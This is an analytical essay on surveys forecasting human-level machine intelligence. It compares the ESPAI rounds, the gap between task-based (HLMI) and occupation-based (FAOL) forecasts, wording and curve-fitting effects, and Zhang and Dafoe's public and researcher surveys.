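Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the 10% date from 2029 to 2027. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August 2022 and the next one opened on 5 October 2023. In the fourteen months between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide publicity, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began working on regulation.

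Grace and colleagues mention these events as background but do not say which of them changed the forecasts. The drop could also have come from the survey itself, a possibility to consider before crediting any of the events.

AI Impacts went from two venues to six in the same year, which is the most obvious possible explanation for the shift, but authors from the four new venues gave similar answers to authors from the original two. Geography could also have contributed, because researchers who studied in Asia give earlier dates and the wider set of venues may have brought in more of them. In 2023 their dates were about 11 years earlier than everyone else's, so even a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would have moved the overall date by only about two years (0.2 × 11).

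Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers with Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. The p-value was .0001, meaning a difference this large would be very rare if opinion had not changed. They ran the test only on people who had named years for fixed probabilities. The other half of the sample always gives later dates, but its 2023 horizon of 34 years was still shorter than the 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

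A change in who replied could have caused some of the drop, for instance if excitement about ChatGPT attracted people who expected HLMI soon. But the mix of respondents would have had to change a great deal while the response rate fell only from 17% to 15%.

The drop therefore looks like a real change of opinion among the people who answer such surveys. What they changed their minds about is less clear. In 2022 the 10% date was seven years away and the 50% date was 38 years away. In 2023 they were four and 24 years away. Both intervals shrank by roughly two-fifths, as if respondents had shortened the whole timeline by the same proportion.

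The researchers' forecasts for individual tasks shortened much less. ESPAI includes questions about tasks such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay or building a payment website from scratch, and 32 of these questions were the same in both years. The average 50% date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 tasks it moved later. Most of these dates were less than ten years away, so they had less room to move. Still, cutting the horizon by two-fifths for a task that was seven to ten years off in 2022 would have moved its date two or three years earlier.

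The share of respondents who reported that their own area of AI was speeding up rose only slightly, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023. AI Impacts measures this by asking whether the area a respondent knows best made more progress in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was 2061, 67% said the second half.

Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for HLMI much more than their forecasts for individual tasks. ChatGPT and its successors may have persuaded them that one system could handle a wide range of work, which matters more for HLMI than for any single task. Alternatively, HLMI may be so remote and abstract that a year of headlines can easily shift the date people give. The date did not revert in the next survey, but this is only weak evidence against the second explanation because AI was still in the headlines.

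Another question in the 2023 survey gives some support to the 2047 forecast. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and used the answers to project when the area would reach that level. Suppose a researcher has worked on translation for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance that remained when she started. At the same pace, the other four-fifths will take another 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI.

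These two figures should not match exactly. The projection leaves out any acceleration, which would make it too long. It also covers one area at a time, whereas HLMI requires every area, including the slowest, and that would make 19 years too short. Respondents also choose the area they know, which is unlikely to be a manual trade such as plumbing.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The method details here come from a press account on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and removed almost a quarter of them because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

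The 50% date for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. This change is less certain than the 13-year drop. The response rate fell by a third between the two rounds, so respondents may have differed more from those in the previous round, and Portfolio gives no margin of error for the new date. But both rounds sampled researchers from the same venues, and the date moved in the same direction as before.

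AI Impacts' 2024 survey had fewer respondents than its 2023 survey, which had 2,778. The AI Impacts website nevertheless describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

The bigger problem is the age of the answers. Researchers gave them at the end of 2024, about 21 months before AI Impacts published them, so none had seen a model from 2025 or 2026. The phrase "Sooner than we thought" in the report's title describes their views at that time.

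A much smaller poll gives some idea of more recent opinion. In October 2026, Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about two-thirds thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed or would arrive within five years: 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought AGI impossible, although just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

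These answers cannot be added to the ESPAI series. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Such a system would not have to do every task, do physical work or cost less than a human worker. The poll also had only 103 respondents, so each percentage point represents about one person. Even so, it makes it risky to quote 2042 as what AI researchers think today.

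### The people who did not answer

The usual objection to ESPAI is its low response rate. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which summarises the 2023 results, was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate. The commenter suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. The comment was about the survey's questions on risk, but the same bias could affect forecasts of dates, as Müller and Bostrom feared with their own poll.

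Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let r be the response rate, F(t) the average probability that respondents give to HLMI by year t, and N(t) the average that the non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is then

r × F(t) + (1 − r) × N(t)

In 2024, about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and their average probability for 2042 was 50%. If the people who did not reply would have averaged 40% for the same year, the figure for everyone would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 40, or 41%, and the 50% date would be later than 2042. If they would have averaged 60%, the figure would be 59% and the date would be earlier. With a response rate this low, the result for the whole group depends mostly on people whose opinions are unknown. Inviting ten times as many people at the same response rate would make the 2042 estimate more precise for those who answer, but would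 not show what the others think.

Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by comparing response rates between groups of researchers, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is some evidence that the sample was not badly skewed, but they could only compare known characteristics, and the nonrespondents' opinions on HLMI are unknown. Two researchers of the same age, from the same country and with the same number of citations could still differ in whether they find the subject worth their time.

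The similar response rates distinguish ESPAI from the 2012–13 poll, in which people from the general-AI conferences were much more likely to reply than the other groups. ESPAI's overall response rate is lower, but the survey shows less sign of favouring one identifiable group, and its respondents had no particular reason to know the organisers.

A different bias probably makes the dates too late. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report warns that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Those who no longer publish there are not invited, so a higher response rate would not fix this. If these researchers expect HLMI earlier than academics do, as their employers' leaders' public statements suggest, the survey leaves out many of the earliest dates. The omission would also have grown from round to round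 as the companies published less, so the series would understate how far opinion in the field as a whole has moved.

Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this kind may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to choose it as a career, so even a survey that every AI researcher answered would leave out most skeptics. This is a reason to read the 2042 estimate as one profession's view of its own prospects. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill at forecasting.

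### How far apart the researchers are

Grace and colleagues describe individual predictions as covering a wide range in both 2022 and 2023, which a single date for each round does not show. They warn against reading the narrower band around their 2023 curve as a sign of growing agreement. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, and it narrowed because nearly four times as many people took part as in 2022.

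The averaged curve can't show how widely respondents' forecasts differed. In 2023 it gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. That average could result if every respondent gave about 10%, or if one in ten was nearly certain and the rest ruled it out.

Respondents knew that they disagreed with one another, but few thought their own views were far from the mainstream. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

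The best-known division is geographical. In the 2016 round, researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away (2046), and those who took it in North America put it 74 years away (2090). The 44-year gap is almost as long as the whole sample's estimate of the time remaining. A researcher who took that degree in Beijing and works in California therefore counts as Asian. Both figures also come from subgroups of a sample of only 352.

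In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those who had studied in North America, but the 44-year gap probably should not be quoted as a current figure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the Asian-educated group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than researchers educated in all other regions combined, including Europe. That is not quite the same comparison, but the whole sample's forecast was by then only 24 years away, which left little room for a gap of four decades.

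### 2042 and the old 2040

The 2012–13 poll put the 50% date for human-level AI at 2040, and the latest ESPAI put it at 2042. Someone who saw only these two figures would think that researchers' forecasts had moved two years later despite twelve years of rapid progress.

The two dates are for different definitions of human-level AI, and ESPAI's is much stricter. A consistent respondent who gave 2042 under ESPAI's definition would have to give the same year or an earlier one under Müller and Bostrom's. Nobody asked respondents for both dates, so how much earlier, if at all, is unknown.

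The respondents also might not have been consistent. In the 2024 round, the 50% date for FAOL was 2098, still 56 years after the 2042 date for HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's question was about professions. If asking about whole jobs leads people to give later dates, ESPAI's respondents might have answered that question with a date after 2042, even though it described an easier machine.

The surveys also sampled different groups. The TOP100 researchers, who are the closest match to ESPAI's sample, gave 2050 rather than 2040. The new date is eight years earlier than theirs and is for a harder goal, although this compares 29 eminent researchers with 1,580 mostly less senior ones.

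The surveys also differ in how they combine answers. ESPAI averages respondents' probability curves, which gives more weight to people who expect HLMI very late, or hardly at all. Müller and Bostrom would probably have reported a date later than 2040 if they had used this method.

The best starting point for measuring how opinion has changed is therefore 2016, when ESPAI first asked its own question. From then to 2024, the 50% date moved 19 years earlier and the horizon shrank from 45 years to 18. Eighteen of those 19 years came after the summer of 2022. The review by Sarma and colleagues mixes up the two series, quoting Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" wording as the definition behind the ESPAI dates. A reader who relied on it would take 2047 as the date for a much less capable machine than the one the surveyed researchers had in mind.

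## How the wording and the arithmetic move the date

AI Impacts assigns ESPAI questions to respondents at random, so each round is partly an experiment on how wording affects forecasts. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which covers every task, and others forecast FAOL, which covers every occupation. In 2023, 774 people answered the FAOL question, fewer than half as many as answered the HLMI question.

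AI Impacts also splits respondents at random between the two forms of question. Half give years for fixed probabilities, and half give probabilities for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent keeps the same form throughout the survey. Because the split is random, the two groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions.

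### Every task and every job

| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, whose appendix gives 2138 rather than 2136 for FAOL in 2016. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

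The gap is puzzling because HLMI seems to guarantee FAOL. If HLMI arrives in 2047, machines will then be able to do everything a surgeon does, from reading scans to closing wounds, better and more cheaply than a surgeon can. The same will be true of every other occupation, so FAOL should also arrive by 2047. The 50% date for FAOL should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, yet in all four rounds it was more than half a century later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent.

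The raw 2023 answers, tabulated by Adamczewski, show a gap between HLMI and FAOL before any curve fitting. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In 2023 their 50% dates for surgeon and AI researcher were later than their date for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task. They expected that within 19 years a machine could carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper on it, but they expected automating the AI researcher's job to take much longer.

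The gap was still unexplained after the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, but Grace and colleagues suggest some possible causes.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume undisturbed science, so people forecasting FAOL may have allowed for wars and other disasters. In the fixed-year group, the average probability for the next 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. For disruption alone to account for this difference, respondents would have to see about a 65% chance (1 − 12.3/34.7) that something will derail AI within two decades. That seems far too high, so the instruction probably explains only part of the gap.

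Another possible cause is the questions that come before FAOL. As well as dating the four occupations, respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and say when machines could do it. This made them think about the hardest case, which is the right one for FAOL because FAOL arrives only when machines can do the last job. The survey did not ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task, so they may have had more typical tasks in mind. The answers for the last occupation and FAOL also moved together. Between 2022 and 2023, the average wait for a 50% chance fell by about 32 years for the last occupation and 38 years for FAOL, but only 12 years for HLMI. This explanation looks the most promising, though it does not obviously account for the late dates for surgeons and AI researchers.

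Drawing on their experience of testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest in their 2024 preprint, but not in the journal version, that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated count against this. If they had been thinking mainly of robots' physical limits, one would expect more manual trades and fewer computing jobs. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39.

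The other suggestion is that people forecasting FAOL were predicting when employers would actually replace workers. This would explain the gap only if respondents overlooked the instruction about feasibility more often when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. That is quite possible, because a question about occupations is more likely to bring to mind licences, unions and customers' habits.

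AI Impacts could test most of these ideas with another random split. It could give some respondents the FAOL question without the occupations before it, and others the same question with the instruction about disruption.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' answers. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years within one definition, but here the difference was 17 years.

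The raw medians for HLMI differ just as clearly, with a 50% chance 20 years away in the fixed-probability group and 40 years away in the fixed-year group.

Adamczewski also found this effect in forecasts of when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson, a nearer and more concrete milestone. In the fixed-year group, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

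No one knows which form of the question gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this in their preprint and give the two equal weight. This is reasonable, but the 2047 estimate therefore depends on a decision to split the sample in half. If AI Impacts had used only fixed probabilities, as Müller and Bostrom did, its 2023 estimate would have been 2040.

Müller and Bostrom fitted no curves, so the closest ESPAI equivalent of their 2040 median is the raw median in the fixed-probability group. In 2023 that was 20 years, or 2043, though ESPAI defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did.

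The share of respondents who answer "never" also seems to depend on whether the form lists it. Müller and Bostrom offered it as an option, and 16.5% of their respondents chose it for the 90% date. ESPAI respondents have to type it into a box meant for a number, and AI Impacts then records it as 100,000,000 years. In 2023 the mean answer for the 90% date for HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four such answers among the group's 875 respondents (less than 0.5%) would produce. The two surveys questioned different people, but a gap this wide suggests that many respondents say "never" only when they see it on the form.

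### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers before averaging, because combining people who answered in different forms requires an estimate of what each would have said about every other year. It first cleans the data, for example by changing "2033" to 10 when the question was about the number of years from 2023, and by removing answers in which the probability falls as time passes. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one answer of that kind.

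Fitting the curves involves some guesswork, especially about FAOL. The median answers from the fixed-year group in 2023 were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Imagine one person who gave exactly these answers. They have said nothing about what happens after 2073, so their 50% date depends on how the analyst continues the curve:

| How the curve continues | 50% date | Probability by 2110 |
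|---|---|---|
| A gamma curve through almost the same points (0.5%, 2%, 10%) | 2181 | 24% |
| A straight line, at the pace of the years from 20 to 50 | 2223 | 20% |
| A constant risk of about 0.28% a year, as in the years from 20 to 50 | 2280 | 19% |

The three curves fit the answers about equally well, but their 50% dates span 99 years. The group's date comes from averaging probabilities, not dates, and by 2110 the curves are only five percentage points apart. The choice of curve may therefore have little effect on the group's date, even if it moves one person's by a century.

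Adamczewski found this in the real data. He objects to the gamma curve because it has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were very bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance that the milestone would arrive within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

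He traces the worst cases to AI Impacts' use of the squared difference between probabilities to measure the error of a fit. This treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. He recommends log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried curves that pass through all three points exactly. His method for fitting these is proprietary, but he published the curves so that others could check them. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast.

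### The mean and the median of the curves

How to combine the curves is a more difficult choice. Suppose that three respondents' curves give these probabilities for HLMI:

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2080 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Sceptic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 70% | 85% |

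The same answers give a 50% date of 2080 if the analyst takes the mean for each year, as AI Impacts does, and 2060 if the analyst takes the median. The sceptic's answers lower the mean for every year, but they affect the median only by being the lowest of the three. If the sceptic gave 40% for 2060 instead of zero, the mean for that year would rise from 40% to 53%, while the median would stay at 50%.

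In 2040 the mean is higher than the median because the optimist pulls it up, but from 2060 it is lower. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the 2023 data for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations. As a result, the median gives a narrower range of dates than the mean and makes the group look more confident.

In the real data the two lines happen to cross near the 50% level, so the 50% date for HLMI alone, or for FAOL alone, is about the same under Adamczewski's method as under the published one. The choice of average mostly affects the earlier and later parts of the forecast.

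For FAOL, the average forecast may reveal little about individual forecasts. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. An average of about 50% in the years after that mostly combines answers from people who are almost certain full automation will have happened and people who are almost certain it won't have.

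Other ways of averaging work badly here. For example, averaging the years that people named, instead of the probabilities, would put the 50% date for HLMI 1,310 years away.

Some forecasters prefer to average odds, using the geometric mean (multiply n numbers together and take the nth root). This gives more weight to extreme opinions. Suppose two people give 1% and 10%, and the first then changes to 0.1%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%. An analyst can avoid this by capping the extreme answers, but then the result depends on the cap. Adamczewski found that capping at 10% and 90% roughly reproduces the ordinary mean. He thinks this cap discards too much, since AI Impacts specifically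 asks for the dates that go with those two probabilities.

He nevertheless has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose it mainly for convenience, since the median of the probabilities gives the same answer as the median of the years.

### One date for two questions

Adamczewski's most consequential change is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question. He puts both sets of answers together, with equal weight, and gets a single forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations:

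| 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the published method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the figure in the paper. The 80% date of 2843 comes from averaging the respondents' curves. A sizeable minority of those curves were still far below 100% even in 2500, so the average takes centuries to reach 80%.

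Combining the questions moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, but the 80% date for both together is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI alone. The earlier date must come mostly from the switch to the median, because adding more pessimistic answers can't have caused it and the choice of curve makes so little difference.

Adamczewski combined the questions partly because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers therefore saw the earlier of two conflicting answers, usually with no sign that the other existed. The sample is small, but it is consistent with how the press reports the survey.

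A good argument against combining the two forecasts is that respondents may have misread one of the questions, for example by predicting adoption instead of feasibility. The combined date would then mix a sound forecast with a mistaken one. Giving the two equal weight is also arbitrary, and reporting 2073 hides the contradiction that makes both forecasts suspect. Adamczewski is only moderately confident in this change. He replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also disagree, and that anyone who objects to combining on principle should object to the 2047 date too. He accepts that a purist might say researchers have no stable opinion on the subject to measure.

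### What changes with the method and what does not

The finding that researchers' forecasts became earlier after 2022 holds up well. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for both HLMI and FAOL, and the change also appears without fitted curves. When Grace and colleagues tested the raw answers of the fixed-probability groups, the average wait for a 50% chance had fallen by 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62). In 2024 both dates moved earlier again, with FAOL moving by 18 years.

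The smaller HLMI change in 2024 is less certain. AI Impacts published a post about the reanalysis in December 2024, while it was collecting that round's answers, and planned to use the new code for later rounds. A smaller code change had already moved the 2022 date by a year, so a little of the five-year shift could have come from how the data were processed.

The size of the change depends on whether one compares the forecast dates or the years remaining until them. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL horizon fell from 142 years to 93 and the HLMI horizon from 38 to 24, so both shrank by a little over a third. Comparing the dates alone would suggest that researchers changed their minds far more about jobs than about tasks, because the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13.

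Before 2022, it is unclear even whether forecasts became earlier or later, since the HLMI date barely moved and the FAOL date became later. In 2023, researchers gave earlier 50% dates than in 2016 but slightly later 10% dates. The 10% date for HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. For FAOL it was 2036, then 2050, then 2037.

The 2023 answers put the 50% date at 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question and the method, so no single year is as reliable as the direction of the change. Grace and colleagues treat such large effects of wording as evidence that the forecasts may not be accurate. Sarma and colleagues also trust the direction but not the precise dates.

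Adamczewski urges people to stop quoting the 50% date alone. He suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would also report how much they disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. This is more informative than a single year, but the dates also depend on how he analyzed the survey data. For HLMI alone, the published method puts the 20% date at 2031, 17 years earlier than his.

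## What Zhang and Dafoe found: the public's 2028 and the researchers' 2060

People cite Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe for two different dates for human-level AI, 2028 and 2060. The 2028 date comes from a survey of American adults that the two ran in 2018, so it is not an expert forecast. The 2060 date comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers that they and five colleagues ran in late 2019.

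The two studies are easy to mix up. Zhang and Dafoe published the public survey in January 2019. The researcher survey came out in 2022, but some people date it to 2019, the year of its fieldwork. For example, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post, lists the researchers' 2060 under "Zhang et al, 2019". Zhang and Dafoe, with three others, also wrote *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 ESPAI round.

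| | Public survey | Researcher survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | June 2018 | September–October 2019 and March 2020 |
| Published | January 2019 | June 2022 |
| People whose HLMI forecasts count | 2,000 American adults | 289 authors from two machine-learning conferences |
| Range of work | "almost all tasks" of economic relevance | The same, specified as more than 90% |
| Standard | Better than the median human | Better than the median human paid to do the task |
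| Form of question | Probability within 10, 20 and 50 years | The same for about half; years for fixed probabilities for the rest |
| Best-known result | 54% by 2028 | 50% by 2060 |

### The public survey

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for the public survey between 6 and 14 June 2018 and kept 2,000 of them, chosen to match census data on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers to correct for remaining differences, including how people had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

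Respondents read Zhang and Dafoe's definition of HLMI, whose only example of a task was asking the kind of subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. They then said how likely such machines were to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, choosing from seven bands that ran from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", or answering "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe converted each band to its midpoint, so "40–60%" became 50%.

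| | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| All respondents, middle half of answers | 30–70% | 50–88% | 70–97% |
| Computing or engineering degree (195 people), median | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Computing or engineering degree, mean | 48% | 67% | 69% |
| No such degree (1,805 people), median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| No such degree, mean | 55% | 71% | 81% |

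The year 2028 comes from the questionnaire, which asked in 2018 about the next ten years, and none of the respondents named it. If Zhang and Dafoe had asked about the next fifteen years, the headline would have been about 2033, with a higher percentage. The Future of Humanity Institute, which housed their research centre, correctly announced the result as the median respondent's 54% chance by 2028 and described the participants as members of the American public.

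The 54% is odd, because none of the bands has a midpoint of 54%. It seems to come from the 255 people (13%) who answered "I don't know" to the ten-year question. Zhang and Dafoe replaced those answers with the average of everyone else's, which was 54%. About 48% of respondents had chosen the 40–60% band or a lower one, and 39% had chosen a higher one, so the median answer, a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028, is one of the replaced answers.

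Among people who gave a probability, the median answer was the 40–60% band, which has a midpoint of 50%. That is close to the published figure but makes the result sound less precise and less like a majority view. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers would not noticeably change the medians for 2038 and 2068.

Even 50% may not mean much, because people often seem to have used the middle of the scale for events they were unsure about. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely each of 15 global risks was over the next ten years, with the same seven bands, and the mean answer for each was between 45% and 69%. It was 49% for an attack with weapons of mass destruction that kills large numbers of people, and 45% for widespread harm from synthetic biology. The mean of 54% for HLMI is within that range, so it may partly reflect how people use the scale.

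Respondents did give higher probabilities for longer periods, though, so they were not simply ticking the middle band every time. For 2068, almost half of those who gave an answer (823 of 1,687) chose "more than 95%". The survey is better evidence that Americans in 2018 expected HLMI within their own or their children's lifetimes than that they expected it by any particular year.

Respondents with a computing or engineering degree were only modestly less confident than others that HLMI would arrive soon or within half a century. The mean probability they gave was seven percentage points lower for arrival by 2028, four points lower for 2038 and 12 points lower for 2068. Only 195 respondents had such a degree, and they were not AI experts as a group, since a degree in civil engineering would have counted.

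### Putting the public and the researchers on one scale

Zhang and Dafoe compared the public with the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI round by averaging fitted curves, as that survey had done. By this method, the public's 50% date was 2026, 35 years before the researchers' 2061.

2026 is a better figure than 2028 for comparison with the researchers' forecast because it was calculated the same way as their 50% date. Zhang and Dafoe had to leave out the survey weights to calculate it, but this can hardly have mattered because the weighted and unweighted answers to the HLMI question are almost identical.

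The questions still differed in form. Everyone in the public survey gave probabilities for fixed periods, while half of the 2016 researchers named years instead. Researchers give later dates when asked about fixed periods, so if the public reacts to the two forms as researchers do, a comparison using only fixed periods would show an even wider gap.

### Did the easier definition produce the early date?

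The public was given a less demanding definition than the 2016 researchers, but Zhang and Dafoe suspected that this was not the only reason for its earlier date. They thought the gap was too large for a difference in definitions to explain, and they had found a similar result in an earlier pilot survey.

Zhang and Dafoe's argument from the size of the gap is weak. In the 2016 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the researchers' date by more than 70 years, so a less demanding definition could well move it by 35.

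The pilot would be better evidence if it had used the researchers' definition. Zhang and Dafoe ran it on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 44% chance of arriving by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These figures are lower than those in the main survey, but 44% by 2027 is still far above the 10% chance within nine years that researchers gave in 2016.

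In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the survey, Zhang said the pilot used "the same definition as we asked AI experts in 2016". The report makes the same claim, but the definition printed there is different. It describes computer systems that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being" and complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average person. It does not require machines to do every task, to cost less than people or to work without human help.

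If the pilot's respondents saw that wording, they were forecasting a much easier milestone than the researchers were, and the pilot does not rule out the definition as the cause of the gap. If Zhang and Dafoe instead printed the wrong text, the pilot supports their view, because its respondents gave an early date under the strict definition too.

Toby Walsh's survey is more useful here because he asked both experts and non-experts when they expected HLMI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) aimed to update Müller and Bostrom's poll with a much larger sample of specialists in AI and robotics. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI. According to Zhang and Dafoe's summary, the median expert predicted a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, and the median non-expert predicted the same chance by 2039.

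Walsh's gap of 22 years suggests that experts and the public really do expect different dates. The gap in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison is 35 years, and the easier definition could account for some of the other 13. But people who read articles about AI may also differ from American adults in general.

Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that the public's early date had surprised her. She acknowledged that the higher bar might explain some of the difference. The public might also have a different idea of what AI is, or might not understand what AI research and development involves. People with technical degrees gave forecasts for 2028 and 2038 that were close to everyone else's, which offers little support for that last explanation, though their degrees may have taught them little about AI research.

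The public does not always give an earlier date than experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results, the public's 50% date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. That milestone is much narrower than HLMI, so the result does not show that the public now expects HLMI later than it did in 2018.

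### The researchers' 2060

In her interview, Zhang mentioned a plan to survey AI researchers again that year, with a question closer to the one the public had answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The team contacted all 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, the conferences the 2016 survey had also drawn on. Most responses arrived between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Some people had received a form with questions missing, so the team sent a corrected version, which respondents completed in March 2020.

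The team received 524 replies, a response rate of 20%. They excluded 214 people who skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose answers did not rise over time as probabilities must, and two who typed unintelligible text instead of numbers. That left 296 people, of whom 289 forecast HLMI, or 11% of those contacted. Respondents were more often doctoral students than a random sample of non-respondents (33% against 20%) and had weaker publication records.

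The new definition required machines to be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" that are economically relevant, and to do each one better than the median human paid to do it in 2019. Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from O\*NET, a database of what current occupations involve.

This definition was much easier to meet than the 2016 one, because machines could still be unable to do up to a tenth of all tasks and could cost more than people. It was still stricter than the public's definition in that it compared machines with people who do each task for a living.

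The surveyed researchers' 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 2034, 2060 and 2107. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method, they got 2032, 2058 and 2106. So the surveyed researchers gave slightly later dates for an easier milestone, though the difference between the two samples was not statistically significant.

Researchers may have become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, with the easier definition hiding the change. Or they may have paid little attention to the details of the definition and given their general impression of when human-level AI would come. We can't tell which from the survey, because Zhang and colleagues did not assign the old and new definitions at random. Either way, the researchers' date was still far later than 2026, even with a definition much closer to the public's.

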